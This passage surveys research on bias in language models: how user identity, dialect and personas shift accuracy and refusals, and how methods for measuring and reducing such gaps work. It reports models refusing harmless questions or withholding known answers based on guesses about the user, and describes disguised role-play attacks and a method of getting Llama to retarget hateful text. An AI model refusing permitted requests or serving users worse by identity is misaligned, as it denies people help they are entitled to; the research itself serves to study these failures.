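In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models with a wider range of user descriptions, most of them unrelated to education. When the user had no connection to the subject, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking about a biologist, the older models often did much worse. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 87.6% to 60.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's did not change. Larger gaps remained on biomedical research questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell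 from 53.2% to 44.1%.

In 868 of 2,000 examined cases where adding an unrelated description of the user changed whether the answer was right, the model claimed not to know the answer, although it had answered the same question without the description. When a user described as a safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli (Greece), one model replied that it could not help with illegal activities. Such errors come from the model's guesses about the user, since the question is harmless.

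*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of false refusals, covering 15 personas and 16 open-weight models. The researchers told the models to answer as a person of a particular gender, race, religion or disability status. On average, the models refused 1.4% of tasks that asked whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% of those that asked how polite a text was, and 14.7% of those that asked how offensive it was.

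Refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied persona to 14.7% for a Black persona. A white persona had the second-highest rate, 12.3%, so the pattern was not simply worse service for minorities. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between personas. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness tasks, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The Qwen models improved in a similar way, but Gemma became worse, with refusals on these tasks rising from 0.2% for the original Gemma 7B to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

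Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas have less influence on more capable models and that earlier research overestimated their effect. The Gemma results show that newer models are not always less affected. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about how models treat users, because the persona described the role the model was playing. A model might decline to speak as a Black person to avoid a caricature and still answer a Black user's questions normally.

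### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely state their race before asking a question, but their dialect may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B respond to each signal. They gave the models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish (Singaporean English).

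Qwen never refused. The researchers counted 1,743 of Gemma's responses as refusals, but only 38 of these cited a policy or declined outright. The rest avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| How the prompt presented the user | Responses that avoided the task |
|---|---|
| Stated to be Black | 630 |
| Stated to be white or Singaporean | 848 (two sets of prompts) |
| African American English | 116 |
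| Singlish | 16 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |

Haq and Saldías's figures support a narrower conclusion than their claim that stated identities trigger safety filters and that dialect gets around them. African American English led to slightly more evasions than standard English with no stated identity, so the dialect did not make Gemma more willing to help. Introducing the user raised evasions for all three groups. The model may also have asked for the full prompt because the sentence was unfinished, whatever its safety training.

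The comparison among stated identities is more reliable because those prompts differed by a single word. After adjusting for prompt difficulty, the researchers found that changing "White" to "Black" raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. They tested only one wording of each prompt and wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help, so native speakers' own messages might have a different effect. Dialect can also affect how a model judges a person's character, which is a form of stereotyping.

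### Gaps in current models

The gap in refusals that Claude 3 Opus showed seems much smaller in current models. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how a stored fact about the user changes advice from models including Gemini, DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku. The researchers predicted that Gemini and DeepSeek would leave out important information at least 10 percentage points more often when the stored fact was that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or was dyslexic. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini with a user who spoke English as a second language. Most of the others were too small to distinguish from chance.

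Stored preferences had a much larger effect. One preference made Gemini leave out important information 64% of the time, up from 16%. If people with less education or weaker English choose different preferences, they could get worse advice even from a model that ignores their identity.

Current models still refuse some users more than others on political questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models survey questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, along with 2,700 user profiles. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 25.5% of questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberals and 11.9% from users described as politically neutral. GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4% overall, with no large differences between groups. In two Llama models, education mattered less than political views or race. A model may reasonably decline to give political opinions,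 but it is harder to justify declining more often for one side. Refusals may be rare on everyday requests. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports none for any of eight identity groups asking for career advice.

The quality of answers still varies with how well a user writes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on aspects such as vocabulary, spelling and how fully it developed its ideas. One extra point on a single aspect was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings on one aspect would therefore be 0.12 to 0.42 points, while a tenfold increase in model size added about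 0.21.

Some of this difference may be unavoidable, since a vague request gives a model less information. That explanation fits the effect of spelling and punctuation less well, and this effect was one of the larger ones. The direction of a gap can also vary between models. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a medical model predicted drug side effects more accurately for less-educated users than for those with postgraduate degrees.

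None of these researchers repeated the 1,817 questions on a 2026 model. The newer results make it unlikely that a short biography would have such a large effect today, but they do not show that models serve all users equally well.

### Why filtering and refusals cannot close an accuracy gap

A model can give one group worse answers for at least two reasons. It may know the answer but withhold it from some users, as Claude 3 Opus did, or it may never have learned facts that matter to the group.

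In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) distinguished models' lack of facts from their difficulty with a language. They asked eight models 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, average accuracy was about 50% for the United States, 49% for the United Kingdom and 20% for Nigeria. Accuracy on the Nigerian questions was 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. The strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions, but no model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

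Most of the gap therefore comes from missing knowledge. The exact figures depend heavily on one survey report, which supplied the answers to 81 of the Nigerian questions. But when Afolabi and colleagues tested their best model on all 54 African countries, it scored 26% on statistics, compared with 96% on culture and 98% on politics.

Filtering cannot supply the missing statistics. If 40 pages in a corpus state Nigeria's fertility rate, a filter leaves 40 or fewer. Deleting false pages could help a model learn the right figure, but only if the corpus also contains true ones. Filters can also widen the gap, as when the word list used to filter C4 removed African American English at a higher rate than other text. If a model has learned a fact but omits it when answering some users, a filter would have to remove the text that taught it to treat those users as less capable. Many ordinary texts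 could teach this prejudice, so finding them all would be hard.

Refusal training has a different limitation, which is that a refusal doesn't answer the user's question. It can still make a model look more accurate. Suppose that members of a group ask 1,000 questions and a model gets 520 right. The developer then trains it to decline when it is unsure, and it declines 400 questions, 120 of which it would have got right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 52% to about 67%, but the group gets 120 fewer correct answers.

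| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 520 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 480 | 200 |
| Refusals | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 52% | 67% |
| Right answers per question asked | 52% | 40% |

The two percentages are related by

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{asked}} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{asked}} \times \frac{\text{right}}{\text{answered}},$$

which after the training gives $0.6 \times 0.667 = 0.4$. Accuracy among answered questions rises by 15 points, while 120 fewer questions get a right answer. The training may still be worthwhile where errors are dangerous, because wrong answers fall by more than half, but the group does not end up better informed. A developer could also equalise two groups by refusing more questions from the better-served one, which would help nobody.

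*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a real task, in which models inferred people's gender and race from their names and could answer "Unknown". Every prompt change that made models classify more people lowered their accuracy on the people they classified. Reporting accuracy only on answered questions can therefore favour models that classify fewer people.

A simple instruction may do more than either defence when a model withholds knowledge. Akpinar and colleagues told models to act as an objective question-answering assistant. This reduced the relative change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on short factual questions, caused by adding an unrelated user description, from 22% to 0.3%. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank only from 89% to 58%. The instruction does not work everywhere, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost nine points on biomedical questions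 with it in place.

### Reporting results by group

A developer first has to notice a gap, and an average can hide one. Suppose that a model answers 52% of questions correctly for a group that makes up 5% of its users, and 92% for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.05 \times 52\% + 0.95 \times 92\% = 90\%.$$

Raising the small group's accuracy to 92% would raise the average by only two points. The developer could get almost the same improvement by raising everyone else's accuracy from 92% to 94%. The average could still be 90% even if the small group never got a right answer, as long as everyone else got one 94.7% of the time.

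Reporting results by group solves this problem if the test includes enough questions from each group. A test of 1,000 questions in the same proportions would contain only 50 from the small group, and the measured 52% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The developer would need over 1,000 questions from that group alone to reduce the margin to three points.

The choice of groups also affects whether a test reveals a gap. For questions in English, the average across the three countries in *NaijaFacts* would be about 40%, which isn't representative of any of them. Grouping results only by language would also have missed most of the gap, because models did badly on Nigeria in every language.

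### Adding data for a group

Training on more text about a group can teach a model facts that data filtering and refusal training cannot, but the results so far are mixed. *NaijaFacts* tested N-ATLaS, a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Despite the equal amounts of data, the model answered 12% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Hausa, 8% in Yorùbá and 6% in Igbo. It scored lower in Igbo than in Yorùbá even though the developers' own evaluators had rated its Igbo more highly.

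This is weak evidence against adding data in general, because examples that teach a model to follow instructions in Igbo need not contain Nigerian statistics, and Afolabi and colleagues did not test the original Llama model for comparison. Results for other regional models have also been disappointing. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which reports accuracy separately for each cultural community, found that models adapted to a region had no extra advantage on riddles from that region.

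Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) test balanced data more directly in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They fine-tuned seven open models with up to 8 billion weights to predict the most common answer that each of 50 groups in Singapore gave in a survey about values. Every group contributed the same number of training questions. They then tested the models on 48 groups defined by new combinations, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. Average accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points, from 45% to about 62%.

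Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy of 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, and gained the least. Tan and colleagues also measured how far each prediction was from the true answer, as a share of the survey question's scale. By their measures, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed in accuracy but widened in error size.

This contrast depends on how one measures a gap. Tan and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest figures by the highest. The table shows both this relative gap and the plain difference for the 13 groups, calculated from results averaged over the models.

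| Measure | Lowest and highest, before | Lowest and highest, after | Difference | Difference divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.1%, 48.9% | 55.2%, 67.7% | 10.8 → 12.5 points | 22% → 18% |
| Size of errors | 0.232, 0.313 | 0.145, 0.215 | 0.081 → 0.070 | 26% → 33% |

When the gaps are calculated by subtraction, the accuracy gap widened and the error gap narrowed, which is the reverse of the published result. Developers who report that a gap has closed should say which measure they used. Large gaps remained by either measure with the balanced data, but even the worst-served group ended up with better predictions than the best-served group had at the start.

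Tan and colleagues suspect that pretraining made some groups' answers easier to learn. If so, groups whose answers are harder to learn would need more examples than the others.

### Training on the worst-off group's loss

A developer can also change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so each group's influence is proportional to its share of the data. Worst-group training, which *Not Safe for All* applied to safety filters, instead minimises $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$.

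Suppose a developer can choose between two models. Model A, described above, is 92% accurate for most users and 52% accurate for the small group. Model B is 88% accurate for most users and 80% accurate for the small group, for an average of 87.6%. Model A's average accuracy is 2.4 points higher, but Model B's accuracy for the worst-off group is 28 points higher.

In practice, a program can give each group a weight $q_g$ and update the weights after each batch of examples:

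$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

The model then trains on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 1.2, one update with $\eta = 1$ changes the weights to about 0.31 and 0.69. The second group's weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer the higher of the two.

The method requires a group label for each training example, and developers often lack these labels. It can also put too much weight on a group just because its questions are harder, which makes the model worse for everyone else. A large model may memorise its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero even though accuracy on new questions still differs between groups. Extra weight also cannot supply missing facts, so a model trained on a corpus without Nigeria's fertility rate would still not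 learn it.

Tan and colleagues recommend penalising gaps between groups during training, or including more examples from the groups that do worst, but they tested neither. A good first step would be to repeat their experiment with the same survey questions and change only the training objective.

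## Refusals that protect some groups more than others

Refusals can also depend on which group a request attacks. A model may decline to write an essay on why Mexicans make poor managers, then write the same essay about Canadians. Researchers measure such differences with paired prompts, which are hostile requests that are identical except for the group they name. A consistent difference in refusals must therefore come from the name of the group.

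Suppose a researcher writes 800 request templates and fills in each one twice, once with Mexicans and once with Canadians. The model refuses both versions of 500 templates and neither version of 200. It refuses only the version about Mexicans for 80 templates and only the version about Canadians for the other 20. The refusal rate is 72.5% for requests about Mexicans and 65% for requests about Canadians. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the 100 templates for which the model refused one version but not the other.

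*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, on 32,800 prompts made by combining 800 templates with 41 groups. Across the board, the models refused requests about Mexicans, Jews and transgender people most often, and requests about Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists least often. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where the differences in its refusal rates were small enough to be due to chance.

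The size of these effects can be worked out from the chi-square statistics that Khorramrouz and Levy report. With $n$ responses sorted into refusals, partial refusals and compliance, Cramér's V is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}},$$

which is 0 if the group makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the response. For gender, V is 0.33 in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o. For nationality it lies between 0.16 and 0.23 in every model, a modest effect.

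Weak protection for one group can put other groups at risk. Khorramrouz and Levy took hostile text that Llama had written about one group and asked the model to adapt it to a group it had refused to attack. In one case, Llama turned an invented news report blaming Taoists for global conflicts into one blaming Jews. Two annotators checked 500 attempts and judged about 90% of them successful, although they sometimes disagreed because the new version was milder than the original.

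### Disguised attacks in English and Portuguese

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested whether models still protect groups when a user disguises a harmful request. They collected about 2,000 hateful statements per group in each language. A language model then rewrote each statement as a request with a disguise, such as role-play or a supposed exercise in logic. They sent the resulting 43,961 prompts, covering 16 groups, to 14 models, which had 1 to 70 billion weights or were of undisclosed size. They measured each model's defence rate, the share of prompts to which it gave no harmful response.

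Within a single model, defence rates differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups. Qwen3 32B resisted 31% of attacks on Black people but only 8% of those on physically disabled people and 7% of those on people with mental disabilities. The table shows how far each group's rate was from the average across models, in percentage points.

| Group attacked | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
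| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

Brito and colleagues suggest that models have learned to protect the groups that Americans discuss most, rather than learning a general idea of hatred. The groups rank in a similar order in Portuguese, which fits this explanation. The gaps between them are smaller in Portuguese, which also fits, since most safety training is in English. But the Portuguese statements came from a different collection, which could also explain the smaller gaps.

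Each group's prompts were based on different statements, although the paper describes the attacks as identical. Some statements were much milder than others. One in English says only that Asians are usually short. A model might miss more attacks on a group because the hatred in them is harder to recognise.

Brito and colleagues also found wider gaps between groups in larger models, but a gap can widen even when disabled people are better protected. Qwen3 1.7B resisted only about 2% of attacks on every group, so its gaps were small. Qwen3 32B protected disabled people better than the 1.7B model did, and protected Black people far better.

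### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

Many tests have no pairs at all, only a collection of toxic and harmless prompts about each group. Raw refusal rates from such a test can mislead, because a group that appears mostly in toxic prompts will have a high refusal rate even if the model protects it poorly. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if all groups had the same mix:

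$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid g) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal} \mid g, t)\, P(t).$$

Here $g$ is the group, $t$ is the type of prompt (toxic or harmless), and $P(t)$ is that type's share of the whole test. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 prompts about each of two groups, and 60% of all the prompts are toxic:

| | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
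|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 630 of 900 (70%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 64% | 46% |
| Group B | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 31% | 52% |

For Group A, the adjusted rate is $0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 46\%$. The model refuses more of the attacks on Group B, although the raw rates make Group A look twice as well protected.

Al Hasan and Biswas report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which in the example would be +18 points for Group A and −21 for Group B. They read a positive figure as overprotection, but Group A has the weaker protection. The subtraction measures only the effect of the mix of prompts. Groups should be compared on their adjusted rates, though these can also hide a problem. A model that refused 50% of toxic prompts and 40% of harmless ones about a group would also have an adjusted rate of 46%, while serving that group worse in both respects. Reporting refusal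 rates for toxic and harmless prompts separately avoids this.

The audit covered 21 open-weight models. Its main source of prompts about groups was ToxiGen, which has about 251,000 statements about 13 groups. Because half of the statements are toxic and half are not, the adjustment made little difference. The largest change was 1.16 points, for Llama 3 8B.

Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, had the highest rate of harmful compliance for any group, at 8.99% for toxic prompts about mental disability. Its rates for the other groups ran from 2.58% to 5.66%. It was the only model for which mental disability was clearly the worst category. DeepSeek-R1 7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, in that category, and most models stayed below 1% for every group. Al Hasan and Biswas's figures therefore don't support their conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less.

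Brito and colleagues also drew their English statements from ToxiGen, so the difference between the two studies probably comes from the disguises. A model that responds safely to an undisguised hateful statement about disabled people may still fail when a user puts the same idea in a story or a logical argument.

Small gaps in such audits are also uncertain because a language model classifies which responses are harmful. Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% with one judge model and 1.12% with another. That difference is several times larger than any gap between groups measured for Llama 3.1 8B with the first judge.

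The audit's evidence on false refusals is stronger because the two judges agreed closely on them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that the mix of test items created most of a gap between groups in how often a model wrongly flagged harmless statements. They asked four models from September 2026 to label statements as hateful or not, a task platforms use to moderate posts. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these errors involved slurs that Black speakers had reclaimed, and the test included reclaimed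 slurs for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only templates that existed for all seven groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points.

Even when statements were identical except for the group named, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. When asked to explain its labels, Hy4 treated a sentence about not being able to stand "women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. These models were labelling text, not refusing requests, but a developer who used one to block hateful requests would protect women less than other groups.

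### Jokes with the roles reversed

A paired prompt can also swap two groups' roles. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then reversed the two. The speaker was a character in the request, not the user. With 80 templates and 33 identities, they sent 48,400 such requests. For identities $A$ and $B$, they measured

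$$\lvert RR(A \to B) - RR(B \to A) \rvert,$$

where $RR(A \to B)$ is the refusal rate when $A$ jokes about $B$. The table gives this gap in percentage points. In each row, models refused more often when the joke was about the group named first.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
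| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so typical gaps were smaller. Disabled people were strongly protected here but weakly protected in Brito and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared disabled people with able-bodied people, while Brito and colleagues compared them with other minorities.

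To separate the speaker's effect from the target's, Kim and colleagues also requested jokes about each group without naming a speaker. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight than when the request named no speaker. Blind speakers lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points. Refusals therefore depended on the relation between the two groups as well as on the target.

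### Unequal histories and equal protection

Some of these gaps may be justified. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the same statement can do more harm to one group than to another. For instance, calling a Muslim a terrorist draws on an existing stereotype, while calling an atheist one does not. Content moderators need to know this because they often decide how urgently to treat a post as well as whether to remove it. By this argument, a model that refuses more jokes about poor people than about rich people may be correctly reflecting a difference in harm.

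Wang and colleagues tested whether ten models could tell when a difference between groups matters. Half of their 16,000 questions called for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. Models that scored close to perfect on older bias tests rarely scored above 75% on these questions. Telling models to avoid bias nearly always made them worse at recognising real differences. Telling them to pay attention to differences helped, but also led them to treat groups differently when they should not have. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports better results when a model first identifies the relevant differences and then decides.

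The argument from history works best for borderline requests, such as a mildly mocking joke, where the likely harm decides the matter. It does not justify helping with a plainly hateful request about anyone. Kim and colleagues similarly think a model should refuse a malicious joke in either direction and write a friendly one whichever groups it names. Their published gaps combine malicious and friendly requests, so it is unclear how much of each gap would be wrong by this standard. History also does not explain why disabled people, who have suffered long and severe mistreatment, had the weakest protection against disguised attacks.

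Equal protection could therefore mean that a model rarely complies with clearly hateful requests about any group, and rarely refuses harmless requests about any group. These rates have to be low as well as similar across groups, because a model like Qwen3 1.7B, which complies with nearly every attack, also treats all groups alike. In borderline cases, differences between groups would be acceptable if the developer could explain them by the likely harm.

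### Bias tests that score only answers

A developer could miss unequal refusals because many bias tests discard refusals before scoring. To examine what this step removes, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. When asked how it would feel, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what to do, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

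Keeping the refusals in the test did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues scored them with seven tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. The tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones nearly always scored polite refusals as unbiased, because they contain nothing offensive. This makes the group with more refusals look better treated.

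Counting refusals as unbiased responses can hide a difference in bias between groups. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts about one group and 40 of 100 about another, and 20 answers in each set are biased. The bias rates are 25% and 50% of answers, but both are 20% of all prompts, even though the model refused the second group's prompts three times as often. In the experiment, counting refusals this way lowered the Llama judge's ratio of bias against North Koreans to bias against Americans from 2.38 to 2.03. One word list showed a rise, but only because it contained "can", which the program found in "I can't".

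Counting refusals takes care. The researchers' first search missed 20 refusals because Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. This made the ratio of refusals on the second set of questions 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias in the answers about that group. Their figures come from a single model that refused, and its refusals may have been a response to sanctions on North Korea rather than to North Koreans as people. *Silenced Biases* (2025) instead suppresses refusals inside the model, so that a test can score the answers that refusals would have hidden.

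### Attempts to close the gaps

Brito and colleagues tried to reduce uneven protection with DPO, the preference method described earlier. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to prefer Gemini's refusals to its own harmful responses, and left out every example about Native Americans. The model's defence rate on attacks against that group still rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out examples of the most effective disguise, which presents hatred as a logical exercise, the defence rate against it rose from 6% to 39%. Protection can therefore extend to groups and disguises missing from the training data.

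The test contained no harmless prompts, so nobody knows whether false refusals also rose. The model may have learned to recognise hatred, or just to refuse anything that mentions a minority. Brito and colleagues also do not report whether the gaps between groups narrowed.

Wang and Song tried an easier remedy for labelling, adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess of missed hate against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. For immigrants, whom the definition did not list, the excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Wang and Song do not report the definition's effect on false alarms.

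Better protection against harmful compliance need not bring more false refusals. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited. Airavata refused half of ToxiGen's harmless prompts but still complied harmfully with 4.2% of the toxic ones, the highest rate of any model in the audit. Qwen2.5 7B refused 3.3% of the harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.01% of the toxic ones.

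## Stereotypes that remain after alignment training

After alignment training, a model can avoid insulting a group but still hold the stereotypes it learned in pretraining. Bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names the group, and covert when the prompt only signals the group, for example through dialect. Filters remove much of the openly racist text from a corpus, and human raters readily mark down racist answers, but both are more likely to miss prejudice about how someone writes, because the text may never mention race.

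### Matched-guise probing

Since about 1960, sociolinguists have played people recordings of the same message in two languages or accents and asked them to describe the speakers. Because the message is the same, differences in the descriptions reveal attitudes towards the speakers' groups. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to language models and calls the adapted version matched-guise probing.

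They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its translation begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real". The researchers placed each version in a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured how probable the model found adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For $n$ pairs of tweets, the association score of an adjective $x$ is

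$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt with the African American English version of tweet $i$ and $s_i$ is the prompt with the standard version. Suppose that "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after the first version of a tweet and 0.002 after the second. That pair contributes $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. How common the adjective is in general does not matter, because it affects both probabilities equally.

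Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also measured overt bias by naming Black and white people in the prompt instead of quoting tweets. The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models associated most strongly with Black people or with African American English. GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, was not trained on human feedback.

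| Model | Race named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives in the last column are less favourable than those American students chose for Black people in a 1933 survey. A general dislike of dialects or non-standard spelling does not adequately explain the result. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" ("about to"), were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

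Dialect also affected the models' decisions about jobs and crime. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious occupations, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the researchers stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so the models could only guess. Dialect influenced those guesses, but the trials did not test how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

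### What preference training changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed, rating each model's top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When prompts named race, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes therefore widened because the overt ones became more favourable, with no clear evidence that the covert ones got worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and GPT-3.5 had also been fine-tuned on example responses, so human feedback may not account for all of the change.

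Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Aligning to What?* by training the models themselves. They applied three methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO, to the base version of Llama 3 8B. All three used the same preference data, which Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. In RLOO, the model writes several responses to each request and a reward model scores them.

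The researchers plotted each adjective's association score against how favourable people consider it. An unbiased model would give a flat line at zero. Llama 3 gave a U-shaped curve. It associated both the worst and the best adjectives with African American English, and the neutral ones with standard English. The curve kept this general shape after all three kinds of training, while overt associations changed more.

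After DPO, the scores on the matched tweets rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every adjective, good or bad, therefore became about 19% more probable after African American English relative to standard English. Because the shift was nearly uniform, the differences between adjectives barely changed, and the bias did not shrink.

Barnhart and colleagues also tried longer training, two other preference datasets and a different base model, Mistral 7B, with similar results. They had GPT-3.5 translate nearly 75,000 preference examples into African American English, in case the model needed more exposure to the dialect, but the overall pattern persisted. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more post-training, came closest to a flat line, but the line was entirely below zero, meaning that the model associated most adjectives, favourable or not, with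 standard English.

These experiments trained only small matrices added to each model, and the preference data was about harmlessness in general. Raters comparing two answers to the same request are unlikely to be judging attitudes to dialect. The results show that ordinary preference training does not remove covert bias as a side effect, but they do not show whether training designed to remove it could succeed.

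### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment increased implicit bias while nearly eliminating explicit bias. They tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining, on 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". Implicit prompts gave the model a list of words and asked it to pair each one with "black" or "white".

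| Test | Base | Aligned | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model treats "black" in the implicit prompts as a colour, so nothing triggers it to avoid a racial stereotype. When they stated that the words were colours, the figure for implicit prompts was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%.

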